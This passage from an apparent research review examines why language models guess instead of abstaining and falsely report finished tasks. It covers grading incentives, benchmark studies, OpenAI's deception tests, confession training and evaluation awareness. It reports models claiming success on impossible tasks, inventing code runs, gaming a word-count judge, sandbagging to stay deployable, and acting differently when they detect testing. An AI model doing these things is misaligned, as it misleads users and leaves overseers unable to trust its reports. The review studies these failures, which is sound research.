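The same mechanism can fail without outside interference. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known" features, which was enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer, even though it had no reliable answer. When the researchers inhibited those features strongly enough, the model declined. Asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors,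 it answered that it couldn't confidently name a paper.

Lindsey and colleagues credit fine-tuning with teaching the model not to guess when it acts as an assistant. If they are right, training made admitting ignorance the default rather than generally penalizing it. The failures would then occur because a familiar name triggers an answer even when the model lacks the relevant fact. Fixing these errors would require a different remedy than fixing a biased reward model, because raising the reward for every admission would also make the model decline questions it can answer, such as those about Michael Jordan.

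The study did not compare checkpoints, though, so it can't show whether supervised examples, preference training or both created the default. A later stage could also have weakened it. The researchers report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose these cases because the method worked on them. They had to change the features by unusually large amounts to alter the replies, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

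## Whether rewards for correct answers suppress admissions more than preferences do

Models may bluff because of rewards for correct answers rather than preference training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, usually gives "I don't know" a score of zero, the same as a wrong answer. It could therefore discourage admissions of inability even if every human rater approved of them.

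### Why guessing beats abstaining

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never a model's best reply to a binary grader, whatever the model believes about the right answer. A binary grader gives every reply either 0 or 1 and every abstention 0. Some reply would earn the point, and the number of possible replies is finite, so at least one of them must have a chance above zero of being right. On average, that reply earns more than the zero for abstaining.

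The gain from guessing can be tiny. A random guess is right about once in 365 tries for a stranger's birthday and about once in 3.4 × 10³⁸ for the MD5 hash of "gremlin". By the theorem, even the second guess has a higher expected reward than admitting inability.

In practice, training usually misses the small advantage that guessing has over admitting inability on very hard questions. In the usual set-up, which *F-GRPO* (2026) describes, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and a program scores each one only on whether its final result is correct. Training then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. If a group contains eight guesses and each has a 1% chance of being right, all eight fail 92% of the time. An admission would get the same score as those failed guesses, so the model learns nothing from the question. The direct pressure against admissions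 is therefore strongest on questions the model often gets right, and almost zero on questions it has little chance of answering.

Some developers subtract a point for a wrong answer instead of giving zero. This doesn't favor admissions over wrong answers if the grading program also counts "I don't know" as wrong, since both replies lose a point.

### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues mainly criticize the tests developers use to compare models. They trace false answers to the base model, which learns to imitate text that states facts confidently. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. They calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on these, so OpenAI's *Why language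 models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says such errors are not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors persist because the best-known tests reward guessing.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four public leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions). In the tenth, WildBench, an AI judge rates replies from 1 to 10. The judge is told to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help solve the user's problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors. An honest admission could therefore score below an invented answer, but they inferred this from the instructions and did not test the judge.

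A later version of the paper, published in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, adds experiments. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked two OpenAI models each of the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA twice, once as written and once with a note that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

| Model | Instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
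|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the note, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it makes almost four times as many errors. With the note, GPT-5-mini has the higher accuracy. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of its extra guesses were right, so abstaining had lost it few correct answers.

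The same figures count against a simple version of the rival explanation, in which training a model to reason determines by itself how often it admits ignorance. Both models reason step by step before answering, and OpenAI released them within four months of each other in 2025, yet their abstention rates differ by 60 points. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on this test, so scores on a test that rewards guessing don't necessarily determine which models a company releases.

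*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) distinguishes the effect of a test from that of a training reward. A reward changes the model's parameters after each batch of answers. A test has an effect only when a developer uses its scores to choose between models, training data or methods. Kalai and colleagues maintain that developers do this throughout a model's development. This is plausible, but their survey covers how tests assign points, not how much those points influence developers. The two roles can also overlap, since developers use some datasets, such as GSM8K, for both training and testing.

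A second experiment shows that a developer who looks only at accuracy could reject a useful method. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this lowered the share of right answers from 49% to 42%, but the published scores imply that it also lowered the share of wrong answers from 44% to 14%.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the cost of an error in the question itself. If a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), then a guess with probability p of being right earns on average

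p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. An abstention threshold of 75% thus requires a penalty of three points. The 2026 version prefers to give t points for abstaining and none for an error, which creates the same incentive and is easier to explain. Stating the number matters because a model can't otherwise know how cautious to be. With a hidden penalty, bold models win some tests and cautious models win others, whereas one model could do well at every stated threshold, though current models often answer too readily even when the question states a heavy penalty.

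With a stated penalty of one point for errors, the answer-twice method raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 and also improved the other three models' scores. The method also scored higher when the question said there was no penalty for errors. But in that condition the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the result doesn't measure abstention.

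Ravikumar says reforming the tests is necessary but not sufficient, and notes that training for honesty has already narrowed the gap in released models, which fits GPT-5-mini's behaviour. Even with reformed tests, a developer might fear that users would reject a chatbot that often abstains.

### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested the effect of a correctness reward directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small open models with PPO on about 40,000 answerable competition problems. In each prompt, they told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. A correct answer earned one point, and errors and admissions earned zero.

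The researchers then gave the models unsolvable problems. One asks which number someone erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers, given the average of the rest. The original problem has a unique solution because it says the list starts at 1, but this version omits that detail, so many lists fit. After ordinary training, a model assumed the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

All four models abstained less after training, on all three sets of unanswerable questions. On UMWP, a set of mathematical word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%. Two of the four were base models that hadn't gone through preference training, so this training alone can reduce admissions. Every training problem had an answer, so the models never received a zero for correctly saying that a problem had none. They seem to have learned a general habit of answering, which carried over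 to questions that had no answer. Ravikumar describes a similar result by Yin and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning on GSM8K made models more likely to call tools they didn't have, even though the training involved no tools.

Abstention could not fall far, however, because before training the models abstained on at most about a fifth of the unanswerable questions on average. The starting rate can be even lower on ordinary school problems. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports 2% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning left the rate at 1–3% when the penalty for errors was too small.

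Shi and colleagues also tried a remedy. They had another model, o3-mini, rewrite 10% of the training problems to make them unanswerable, and gave a point for "I don't know" on those. The table compares ordinary training with training on this mixture. SelfAware consists of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live.

| Model | UMWP abstention, ordinary | Mixed | SelfAware abstention, ordinary | Mixed | GSM8K accuracy, ordinary | Mixed |
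|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% | 80% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% | 83% | 79% |

The three larger models learned to abstain on most of these questions with a modest loss of accuracy. The smallest needed more examples, and its abstention rate rose to about 90% when 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. But when half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

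This does not contradict Kalai and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that abstaining always scores zero. Here, abstaining is the correct answer to some problems. Suppose a problem has probability q of being unanswerable, and the model has probability s of solving it if it is answerable. Abstaining scores q on average, and answering scores (1 − q) × s. If one problem in ten is unanswerable and the model can't tell which, abstaining scores higher whenever the model's chance of solving an answerable one is below 11%. The mixture therefore also rewards giving up on very hard problems that do have answers.

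That incentive might explain why the three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on a 2023 mathematics competition, more than they lost on the easier school problems. But the smallest model lost the most and barely learned to abstain, and the competition has only 40 problems, so some of the loss may be due to chance. Faulty training data could also contribute. Two of the researchers checked 300 of the problems o3-mini rewrote and judged that 87% were rewritten properly.

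Shi and colleagues take the 99% on SelfAware as a sign that the model had learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge, but all the answerable questions in their evaluation were mathematical. A model that replied "I don't know" to every question outside mathematics would score 100% on SelfAware, and these tests would not show that it also gave that reply to answerable questions.

### Reasoning models on AbstentionBench

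AbstentionBench is the best-known evidence that reasoning training makes models abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, including mathematics and science problems with the context removed. They report that reasoning training cut abstention by an average of 24%. That figure comes from the last two rows of this table and is in percentage points. Relative to the earlier rates, abstention fell by 30% and 39%.

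| Model before and after the added training | Abstained when it should, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO version, then RLVR | 53% | 51% |
| Tülu 3 70B, DPO version, then RLVR | 67% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, then DeepSeek R1 Distill | 66% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, then s1.1 | 71% | 43% |

However, neither of the models with the large falls went through RLVR. Both were produced by supervised fine-tuning: DeepSeek R1 Distill is Llama fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek R1, and s1.1 is Qwen fine-tuned on about 1,000 worked solutions. They may have learned to always answer from a teacher model that had learned this through rewards for correctness, or their training examples may have contained too few unanswerable questions. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

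Only the Tülu models isolate the RLVR stage. Their abstention rose by ten points after DPO, then fell by one or two after RLVR. RLVR also raised accuracy by only one point in the smaller model and not at all in the larger one, so a longer run that improved accuracy more might also reduce abstention more. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, abstained on 66% of the questions that called for it, close to GPT-4o's 69%. The two models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but o1's result suggests that such training doesn't always destroy abstention.

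Models often detect a problem with a question but answer it anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of doubt in the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain when it isn't. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose while abstention stayed flat or fell. Instructions that described when to abstain did increase abstention, which suggests that part of the problem is what the models have learned to put in a final answer, rather than their ability to detect a flawed question.

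Newer models err both by answering when the information is insufficient and by wrongly claiming that it is. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four 2025 models lists of people's preferences and asked questions that the lists did not always settle. All four did much worse when the correct answer was that nothing followed from the information. When asked which of two bundles of items someone would prefer, they nearly always chose the one with the best single item, usually without mentioning that this was an assumption. But when asked whether someone preferred one item to another, GPT-5.2 and the open model OSS-120B often declared the items incomparable even though the stated preferences implied an answer.

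A model trained only to avoid abstaining would be unlikely to make that last mistake. Still, "this can't be determined" is a claim about the question, which a program can check against an answer key, while "I don't know" is a claim about the model. Shi and colleagues, Hosseini and colleagues, and much of AbstentionBench measure the first kind of reply, so they offer only indirect evidence about a model that lacks a fact other people know.

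### Which pressure is stronger

Under the earlier formula for missed errors, a guess earns 1 − d(1 − p), where p is its chance of being right and d is the share of wrong answers caught. A program with a reliable answer key catches every wrong answer, so d is 1 and a guess earns p. An admission earns nothing. The table shows how much more a guess earns than an admission from such a program and from two raters who approve 40% of admissions.

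| Chance the guess is right | Program | Rater who catches half the errors | Rater who catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.29 |

The program's column never drops below zero, so a binary reward can't favour an admission on a question that has an answer. A careful rater can. But the careless rater penalizes admissions ten times as heavily as the program when a guess is almost certainly wrong, which is when an admission would be most useful. In general, the preference penalty is larger if

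(1 − p)(1 − d) > a

where a is the share of admissions that the rater approves. The left side is the share of guesses that are wrong and still get approval. Raters like Nahar and colleagues' participants, who were much more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, would probably meet this condition on most hard questions.

These numbers compare incentives for a single reply, but the training runs also differ in other ways. Developers often run RLVR with little or no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so even a small advantage for guessing can add up over a long run. RLVR also usually covers mathematics and code, while preference data include many of the everyday questions that users ask. A binary reward may therefore have less influence on how a chatbot answers a question about a village schoolteacher, unless the habit of answering spreads as it did in Shi and colleagues'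 models.

Studies have linked both methods to overconfidence. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) followed four training recipes from supervised fine-tuning to preference training. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose in all four, by 0.093 on average, with almost no change in accuracy. Most of the rise disappeared when the researchers rescaled each model's probabilities with a single correction. Preference training had therefore made the models more confident in general, but they could still tell their likely errors from their right answers about as well as before.

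Huang and colleagues traced two families of open models through each stage of training and conclude that DPO and RLVR both add to confident errors. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began to reason. This matters if a developer wants the model to decide early whether a question is worth attempting.

Researchers could settle the matter by training the same fine-tuned model in several separate runs on the same questions, many of them beyond its knowledge. One run would use a reward model built from human votes, and another would use a binary answer key. A third would use DPO on pairs built from the answer key, to separate the effect of the labels from that of the algorithm. The researchers would compare the runs at equal distances from the starting model and count admissions separately for questions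 that have no answer and questions whose answer the model lacks.

None of the studies described so far does all of this. *Know When You're Wrong*, which compared training methods on the same data, comes closest, but it measured calibration instead of admissions. The comparison of Tülu checkpoints measured abstention, but RLVR came after DPO and used different prompts. Wen and colleagues compared rewards for apparent correctness with rewards for true correctness, but their tasks didn't allow the model to admit inability.

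## Admitting failed tasks, broken tools and missing files

Chatbots increasingly work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An honest agent that fails has to admit that it couldn't do the task, which is different from admitting that it doesn't know something. A dishonest agent might instead report that the task is done.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), the Chinese edition of GPT-5's launch announcement, describes a user asking the model to turn on a computer's Wi-Fi radio with code from a repository, and to report back once the radio is on. In its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before replying, the model writes that it can't do this in its environment and ought to explain why. It then tells the user that the Wi-Fi radio is now enabled.

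The model gave that reply before OpenAI trained it to admit such failures. After the training, it reports that it is in a sealed container with no access to the radio, and explains how the user could run the code on their own machine.

### Why this admission is harder to reward

A grader can check an answer about the capital of Peru against an answer key. After a long task, the grader often sees only the final report, and "the Wi-Fi radio is now enabled" reads the same whether or not it is true. To catch a false report, the grader has to inspect the computer, rerun the code or read the record of every step, which can take as long as the task itself. Graders therefore miss many false reports, which rewards models for bluffing.

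Admissions of failure need checking too, because an agent might say "I couldn't do it" after twenty attempts or none. A grader who rewards the admission every time teaches the agent to give up. Even the honest reply about the radio contains claims that the user would have to check. It names the file that holds the Wi-Fi code, but the agent wrote earlier in its chain of thought that "the module doesn't exist". If both statements refer to the same module, one of them is wrong.

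A developer who can't check every report could check some of them and fine the agent for false ones. Suppose a false report of success earns one point if nobody checks it and loses k points if somebody does, while an admission earns a points. If the grader checks a share c of the reports, a false report earns on average

(1 − c) − c × k

An admission of failure scores higher on average than a false claim of success when c is greater than (1 − a) / (1 + k). Here c is the share of reports the grader checks, a is the score for an admission, and k is the penalty for a false claim that is caught; an unchecked false claim scores one point. If an admission scores 0.4 points and there is no penalty, the grader has to check more than 60% of reports. With a penalty of five points, it has to check just over 10%. But the penalty also applies to an agent that sincerely but wrongly believes it has finished,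 and the calculation assumes that checks are always accurate.

### Questions about deleted images

Developers can avoid the checking problem by making a test task impossible. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers the model's risks and how OpenAI tested for them, describes the best-known example. OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, so any confident answer describes a chart that the model was not given.

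OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, while the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering did so 9% of the time. These figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), and the system card gives them in rounded form.

The system card compares the two models on three other tests of the same kind. In the first, OpenAI broke the browsing tool the model needed. In the second, OpenAI gave the model coding tasks with an obstacle it couldn't overcome, such as missing network access. The third is AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues' collection of flawed and unanswerable questions.

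| Test | Failure rate, o3 | GPT-5 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about deleted images | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| AbstentionBench | 56% | 47% | 16% |

In the first three rows, a failure is a reply that OpenAI classed as deceptive. In the last row, a failure is an answer to a question on which the model should have abstained. GPT-5 still answered almost half of those questions, so a model can become much better at admitting that a file is missing while improving only slightly at recognizing a bad question.

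OpenAI defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. The radio example clearly qualifies, because the model first reasons that the task is impossible. An answer about a deleted chart is harder to classify. If nearly every chart question in training came with its chart, o3 may have answered out of habit without noticing that this one was missing. The 86.7% figure counts invented answers whether or not the model had reason to know they were invented.

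### Claims to have run code

Other researchers had already found o3 describing work it had not done. In April 2025, Neil Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The model had no tool for running code in their tests, but it often claimed to have run some. When a user asked for a large prime number, it gave a number and described how it had tested it. The number wasn't prime, and when the user pointed this out, the model blamed a copying error. In another conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT.

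Chowdhury and colleagues suggested several causes. Some could affect any chatbot, such as a tendency to agree with users, or the use of graders that can't check what a model claims to have done. But they found false claims of this kind more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its GPT models of the time, so they also looked for causes specific to reasoning models. One possible cause is training that rewards only correct final answers, which would reinforce pretending to run code if that sometimes helps a model reach the right answer.

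Another possible cause is that OpenAI's system discarded o3's reasoning after each reply. When a user then asked how the model had found its prime number, it no longer had any record of the process and could either admit this or make something up. This would explain the excuses better than the first false claim, which the model wrote while its reasoning was still available. The researchers had no access to o3's training and offered all of these causes as hypotheses.

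Halstead and Westover examined similar behaviour in o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. They gave it a program and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written and report the result, which was beyond its abilities. Without a chain of thought, it can be hard to tell whether a false answer is a mistake, an attempt to please or a deliberate deception. They report that o3-mini's chain of thought frequently revealed intent to deceive.

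Halstead and Westover suspect that the deception comes from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about its written rules before they reply. They argue that the deception might follow predictably from this method, but they also list rival explanations and experiments that could distinguish between them. Unlike the two explanations considered so far, raters' tastes and an answer key, this one involves training that OpenAI meant to improve the model's conduct.

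### Rewarding models for admitting failure

OpenAI's remedy for GPT-5 was to set it tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and reward it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. OpenAI built these tasks around three problems it had seen in earlier reasoning models:

- **Coding with an obstacle.** The agent lacks network access or hardware that it needs, or the task is too large for it.
- **Broken tools.** The agent needs a tool such as a web browser to answer, but OpenAI has disabled the tool or made it return error codes.
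- **Missing input.** The user's request refers to something that OpenAI has removed, such as an image.

This solves the grader's problem because OpenAI knows which tasks are impossible and can reserve the reward for those. Shi and colleagues did much the same when they made mathematics problems unsolvable. Unlike an unsolvable problem, though, a broken tool usually leaves a sign, such as an error code. The model can learn to admit failure when the sign appears, without learning to give up on anything difficult. A task that is "too large" has no such sign, so a model rewarded for declining it may also decline tasks that are merely long.

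The training tasks closely resemble the tests. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on requests with missing images and then tested it on questions with missing images, so the 9% is good evidence that the model learned what it was taught, but weaker evidence that it is honest in general. GPT-5 also differs from o3 in many ways besides this training. Still, the results suggest that the training mattered, because GPT-5 improved far more on the three tests that most resemble the training than on AbstentionBench.

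OpenAI used an automated monitor to look for deception in the chains of thought from a large set of conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On a separate set of labelled conversations, 81% of its flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases.

Those accuracy figures may not hold for ordinary traffic, where deception is rarer. If the monitor wrongly flagged only 1% of honest responses, those errors would make up almost half of GPT-5's 2.1% rate. The rate also combines serious deception with minor cases and covers much more than false reports of success. The one category where GPT-5 did worse than o3 was choosing not to cite sources when instructed to, often because there were no relevant sources. A monitor that looks for deceptive reasoning will also tend to miss cases where an agent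 reports success by mistake.

### Confessions

Staged obstacles work only for failures that the developer has thought to stage. In December 2025 OpenAI described a more general method, which it calls confessions and tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the user's request, and the usual rewards for correctness, helpfulness, style and safety apply to that answer.
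2. A further message asks the model for a report on the answer. The report lists every explicit or implicit instruction the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether it satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
3. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty. It looks at whether the list is complete, whether the assessment is accurate and whether the report covers the uncertainties.
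4. This score affects only the training of the report. An admission of cheating doesn't reduce the reward for the answer.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain the last step with an example. A model faces a programming task so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training for the highest reward will teach the model the trick. Suppose a false denial would also fool the confession judge half the time. Confessing then earns more reward on average if the judge can verify an honest confession more than half the time.

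Keeping the two rewards separate gives the model a reason to confess. If the judge verifies an honest confession 90% of the time, a model that uses the trick and confesses earns 0.5 for the answer and 0.9 for the report, or 1.4 in total. If it denies using the trick, it earns 0.5 for each, or 1.0. But if the model lost its reward for the answer by confessing, it would earn only 0.9, and training would favour denial. The method's main limit is that the trick still earns 0.5 for the answer, so nothing discourages the model from using it.

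Barak and colleagues expect honest confessions to be easy to verify because the judge has to check only the fault the model points out, instead of searching the whole answer. A model that cheated on purpose can also supply the evidence. Confessions therefore help graders find errors they would otherwise miss.

OpenAI tested this idea with a judge that was bad at counting. One prompt asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whether or not the count was right, and the judge often accepted these labels. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the bad answers. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model confessed to nearly all of its failures. In its confession for the letter, it reported that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

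Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the average probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. OpenAI defines this as a share of all responses, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so it isn't the chance that a given violation goes unreported. That chance would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half of its responses, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

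Most of the missed confessions occurred when ambiguous instructions confused the model or when it hadn't detected its own mistake. So the method works best when a model has the information it needs to admit failure, as in the radio example, and less well when it has a false birthday in its memory and no sign that anything is wrong.

In a follow-up with a newer training run, Barak and colleagues compared the model's confessions before and after training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because it seldom made false confessions even before training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version more often listed the misbehaviour as a failure to meet a specific objective and less often wrote that it was unsure whether anything had happened.

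Results seemed to get worse on one test, which measured sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) by telling the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, more confessions fell short of a full admission. On inspection, most of these were borderline cases in which the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but not to doing so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues treat this as an apparent regression rather than a real one. But the motive matters here, because without it a report of wrong answers reads like an honest admission of inability, even though the model could have answered correctly.

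The assumption that honesty is easier than lying may also weaken as models improve. A model that can predict which denials a judge will accept gains less by confessing, and it might learn to confess to a trivial fault and leave out a serious one. Checking a report that everything went well is as hard as checking the work. OpenAI calls its results a proof of concept, based on relatively little computation and data.

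The method has two practical advantages over staged obstacles. Judging a confession doesn't require knowing whether the model really complied, so a developer could collect confessions on every training task, not just specially built ones. The model also writes its confession with its earlier reasoning still available, so it doesn't have to make up an account of what it did, as o3 may have had to when users questioned it later. Confessions worked even when the model had answered without any chain of thought.

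Confessions are also limited to the questions the developer asks. Barak and colleagues note that a chain of thought may reveal a problem nobody had anticipated, which a report with fixed headings might leave out. They tested giving an automated monitor the confession, either along with the chain of thought or instead of it. This improved the monitor's performance in some tests, but in many a monitor with confessions did worse than one with the chain of thought. Many of those tests measured whether a hint had influenced the answer, which a model wouldn't be expected to confess as wrongdoing.

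### Newer models

Anthropic has tested whether models report failure honestly by having them summarize a coding session in which tests fail and some features are missing. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports that Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

This is a large improvement on a realistic task, but the evidence of failure is already in the session, so the model only has to report it. In real work, an agent first has to look for that evidence. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes six recurring patterns of failure in 886 real sessions from Anthropic's own daily work with Mythos 5, the restricted model released with Fable 5. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort, and presented guesses as facts. An agent that never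 runs the tests has no failed tests to report, so it could summarize its work honestly and still mislead its user.

Later models did not improve in every respect. In September 2026 Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its recent models, because it more often followed a developer's instructions to assert things it knew to be false. This is different from hiding a failed task, but an agent that follows such instructions could also falsely report success if told to.

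During a biology exercise, Mythos 5.2, released in November, overestimated the novelty of ideas that were only minor variations on existing work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this finding from Anthropic's system card. This kind of error is harder for a scientist to catch than an invented file, because the work is real but its description is inflated.

OpenAI has had to widen its deception tests as new forms of deception appeared. In the March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI repeated the tests from the GPT-5 card and added two behaviours it had found in GPT-5.1, which the older tests would have missed. GPT-5.1 had asked for confirmations it didn't need and had used a calculator tool to avoid giving citations.

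A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test. It could learn to notice traps such as a deleted image or a disabled browser. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 reasoned about how it would be graded in 48% of samples, and in 14% it showed awareness that the test concerned its alignment. Apollo Research couldn't rule out that the model behaved better in the tests than it would in real use, but found no consistent relation between awareness and deception within any one test environment.

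Newer models still have this problem. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5, Anthropic linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a related warning, added six days after publication, that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. OpenAI's figures of 4.8% and 2.1% are less affected by evaluation awareness because they come from conversations like those in ordinary use rather than from tests staged to trap the model.

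### Preferences or task rewards

OpenAI mostly blames rewards when models lie about completing a task. In its GPT-5 announcement, it says reasoning models may learn to do this to get a high reward. In the system card, it adds that models may learn to trick fallible graders, and that some deception may instead come from text used in the first stage of training. "Fallible graders" could mean programs with incomplete tests, AI judges or reward models trained on human votes, so the phrase doesn't identify which kind of training is responsible.

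The missing-image test suggests that task rewards, or a lack of suitable examples, are a more likely cause than preference training. A person comparing two replies would probably notice that there is no image and reject an invented description of it. A program that compares answers with a key wouldn't detect the missing image, and if all its questions come with images, checking for one never increases the model's reward. Transluce's comparison supports the same conclusion, because OpenAI's GPT models had also gone through preference training but made fewer false claims about running code than OpenAI's reasoning models.

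False reports on coding tasks are harder to attribute to a grading program. A program that runs tests on the agent's code typically ignores the agent's closing message, so writing "All tests pass" doesn't raise the score, whether or not it's true. If training rewards the false message directly, the reward has to come from a grader that reads the message, such as a reward model or an AI judge. Otherwise the agent must have learned the habit elsewhere, perhaps from other training tasks or from human-written text in which finished work ends with a cheerful summary.

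The word-count experiment is the clearest case of an evaluator at fault. A few lines of code could have counted the words, but the AI judge often accepted the stated count, "(12)". It missed the errors, and the model learned to make them harder to notice. Nothing suggests that the judge gave lower scores to admissions.

On this evidence, false reports of success come more from graders who can't check the work than from graders who prefer a pleasant lie. Preference training and task training both have graders who can't check the work, so the distinction matters less here than it does for "I don't know". To measure the effect of preferences, a developer could train two copies of an agent on the same coding tasks with the same tests, and also score one copy's closing messages with a reward model built from human votes. If only that copy began to report work it hadn't done, the votes would be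 the cause.

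## Teaching "I don't know" through examples and preference pairs

To teach a model to admit that it doesn't know something, developers first have to find out which facts it lacks, usually by asking it each question several times. They can't easily delete a single fact from a model, the way they can delete an image to make a task impossible.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Palau?" ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Two answers are Ngerulmud, which is right, and eight are Koror, the former capital. The developer then takes three steps:

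1. Calculate the share of right answers, here 0.2.
2. Compare it with a cut-off. The question counts as known if the share reaches the cut-off, and as unknown if it doesn't.
3. Train the model to give a right answer to known questions, usually one of its own, and "I don't know" to unknown ones.

*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) used a cut-off of 0.1, so the Palau question counts as known. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used 1.0, so a single wrong answer makes a question count as unknown. From the same ten answers, the first method would train the model to answer "Ngerulmud" and the second would train it to admit ignorance.

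A cut-off is an abstention threshold set through training examples. Under Kalai and colleagues' formula, a cut-off of 0.1 is right if the penalty for a wrong answer is one ninth of the reward for a correct one, and no finite penalty justifies a cut-off of 1.0.

Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of how often the model answers a question correctly. If it is right 90% of the time, it has a 35% chance of getting all ten right, so a cut-off of 1.0 usually marks the question as unknown. With a cut-off of 0.1, one right answer is enough to mark a question as known, and a model that is right only 5% of the time has a 40% chance of giving at least one.

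### Supervised examples

The early studies used small open models from 2023, so their figures are now history, but newer methods still build on their labels.

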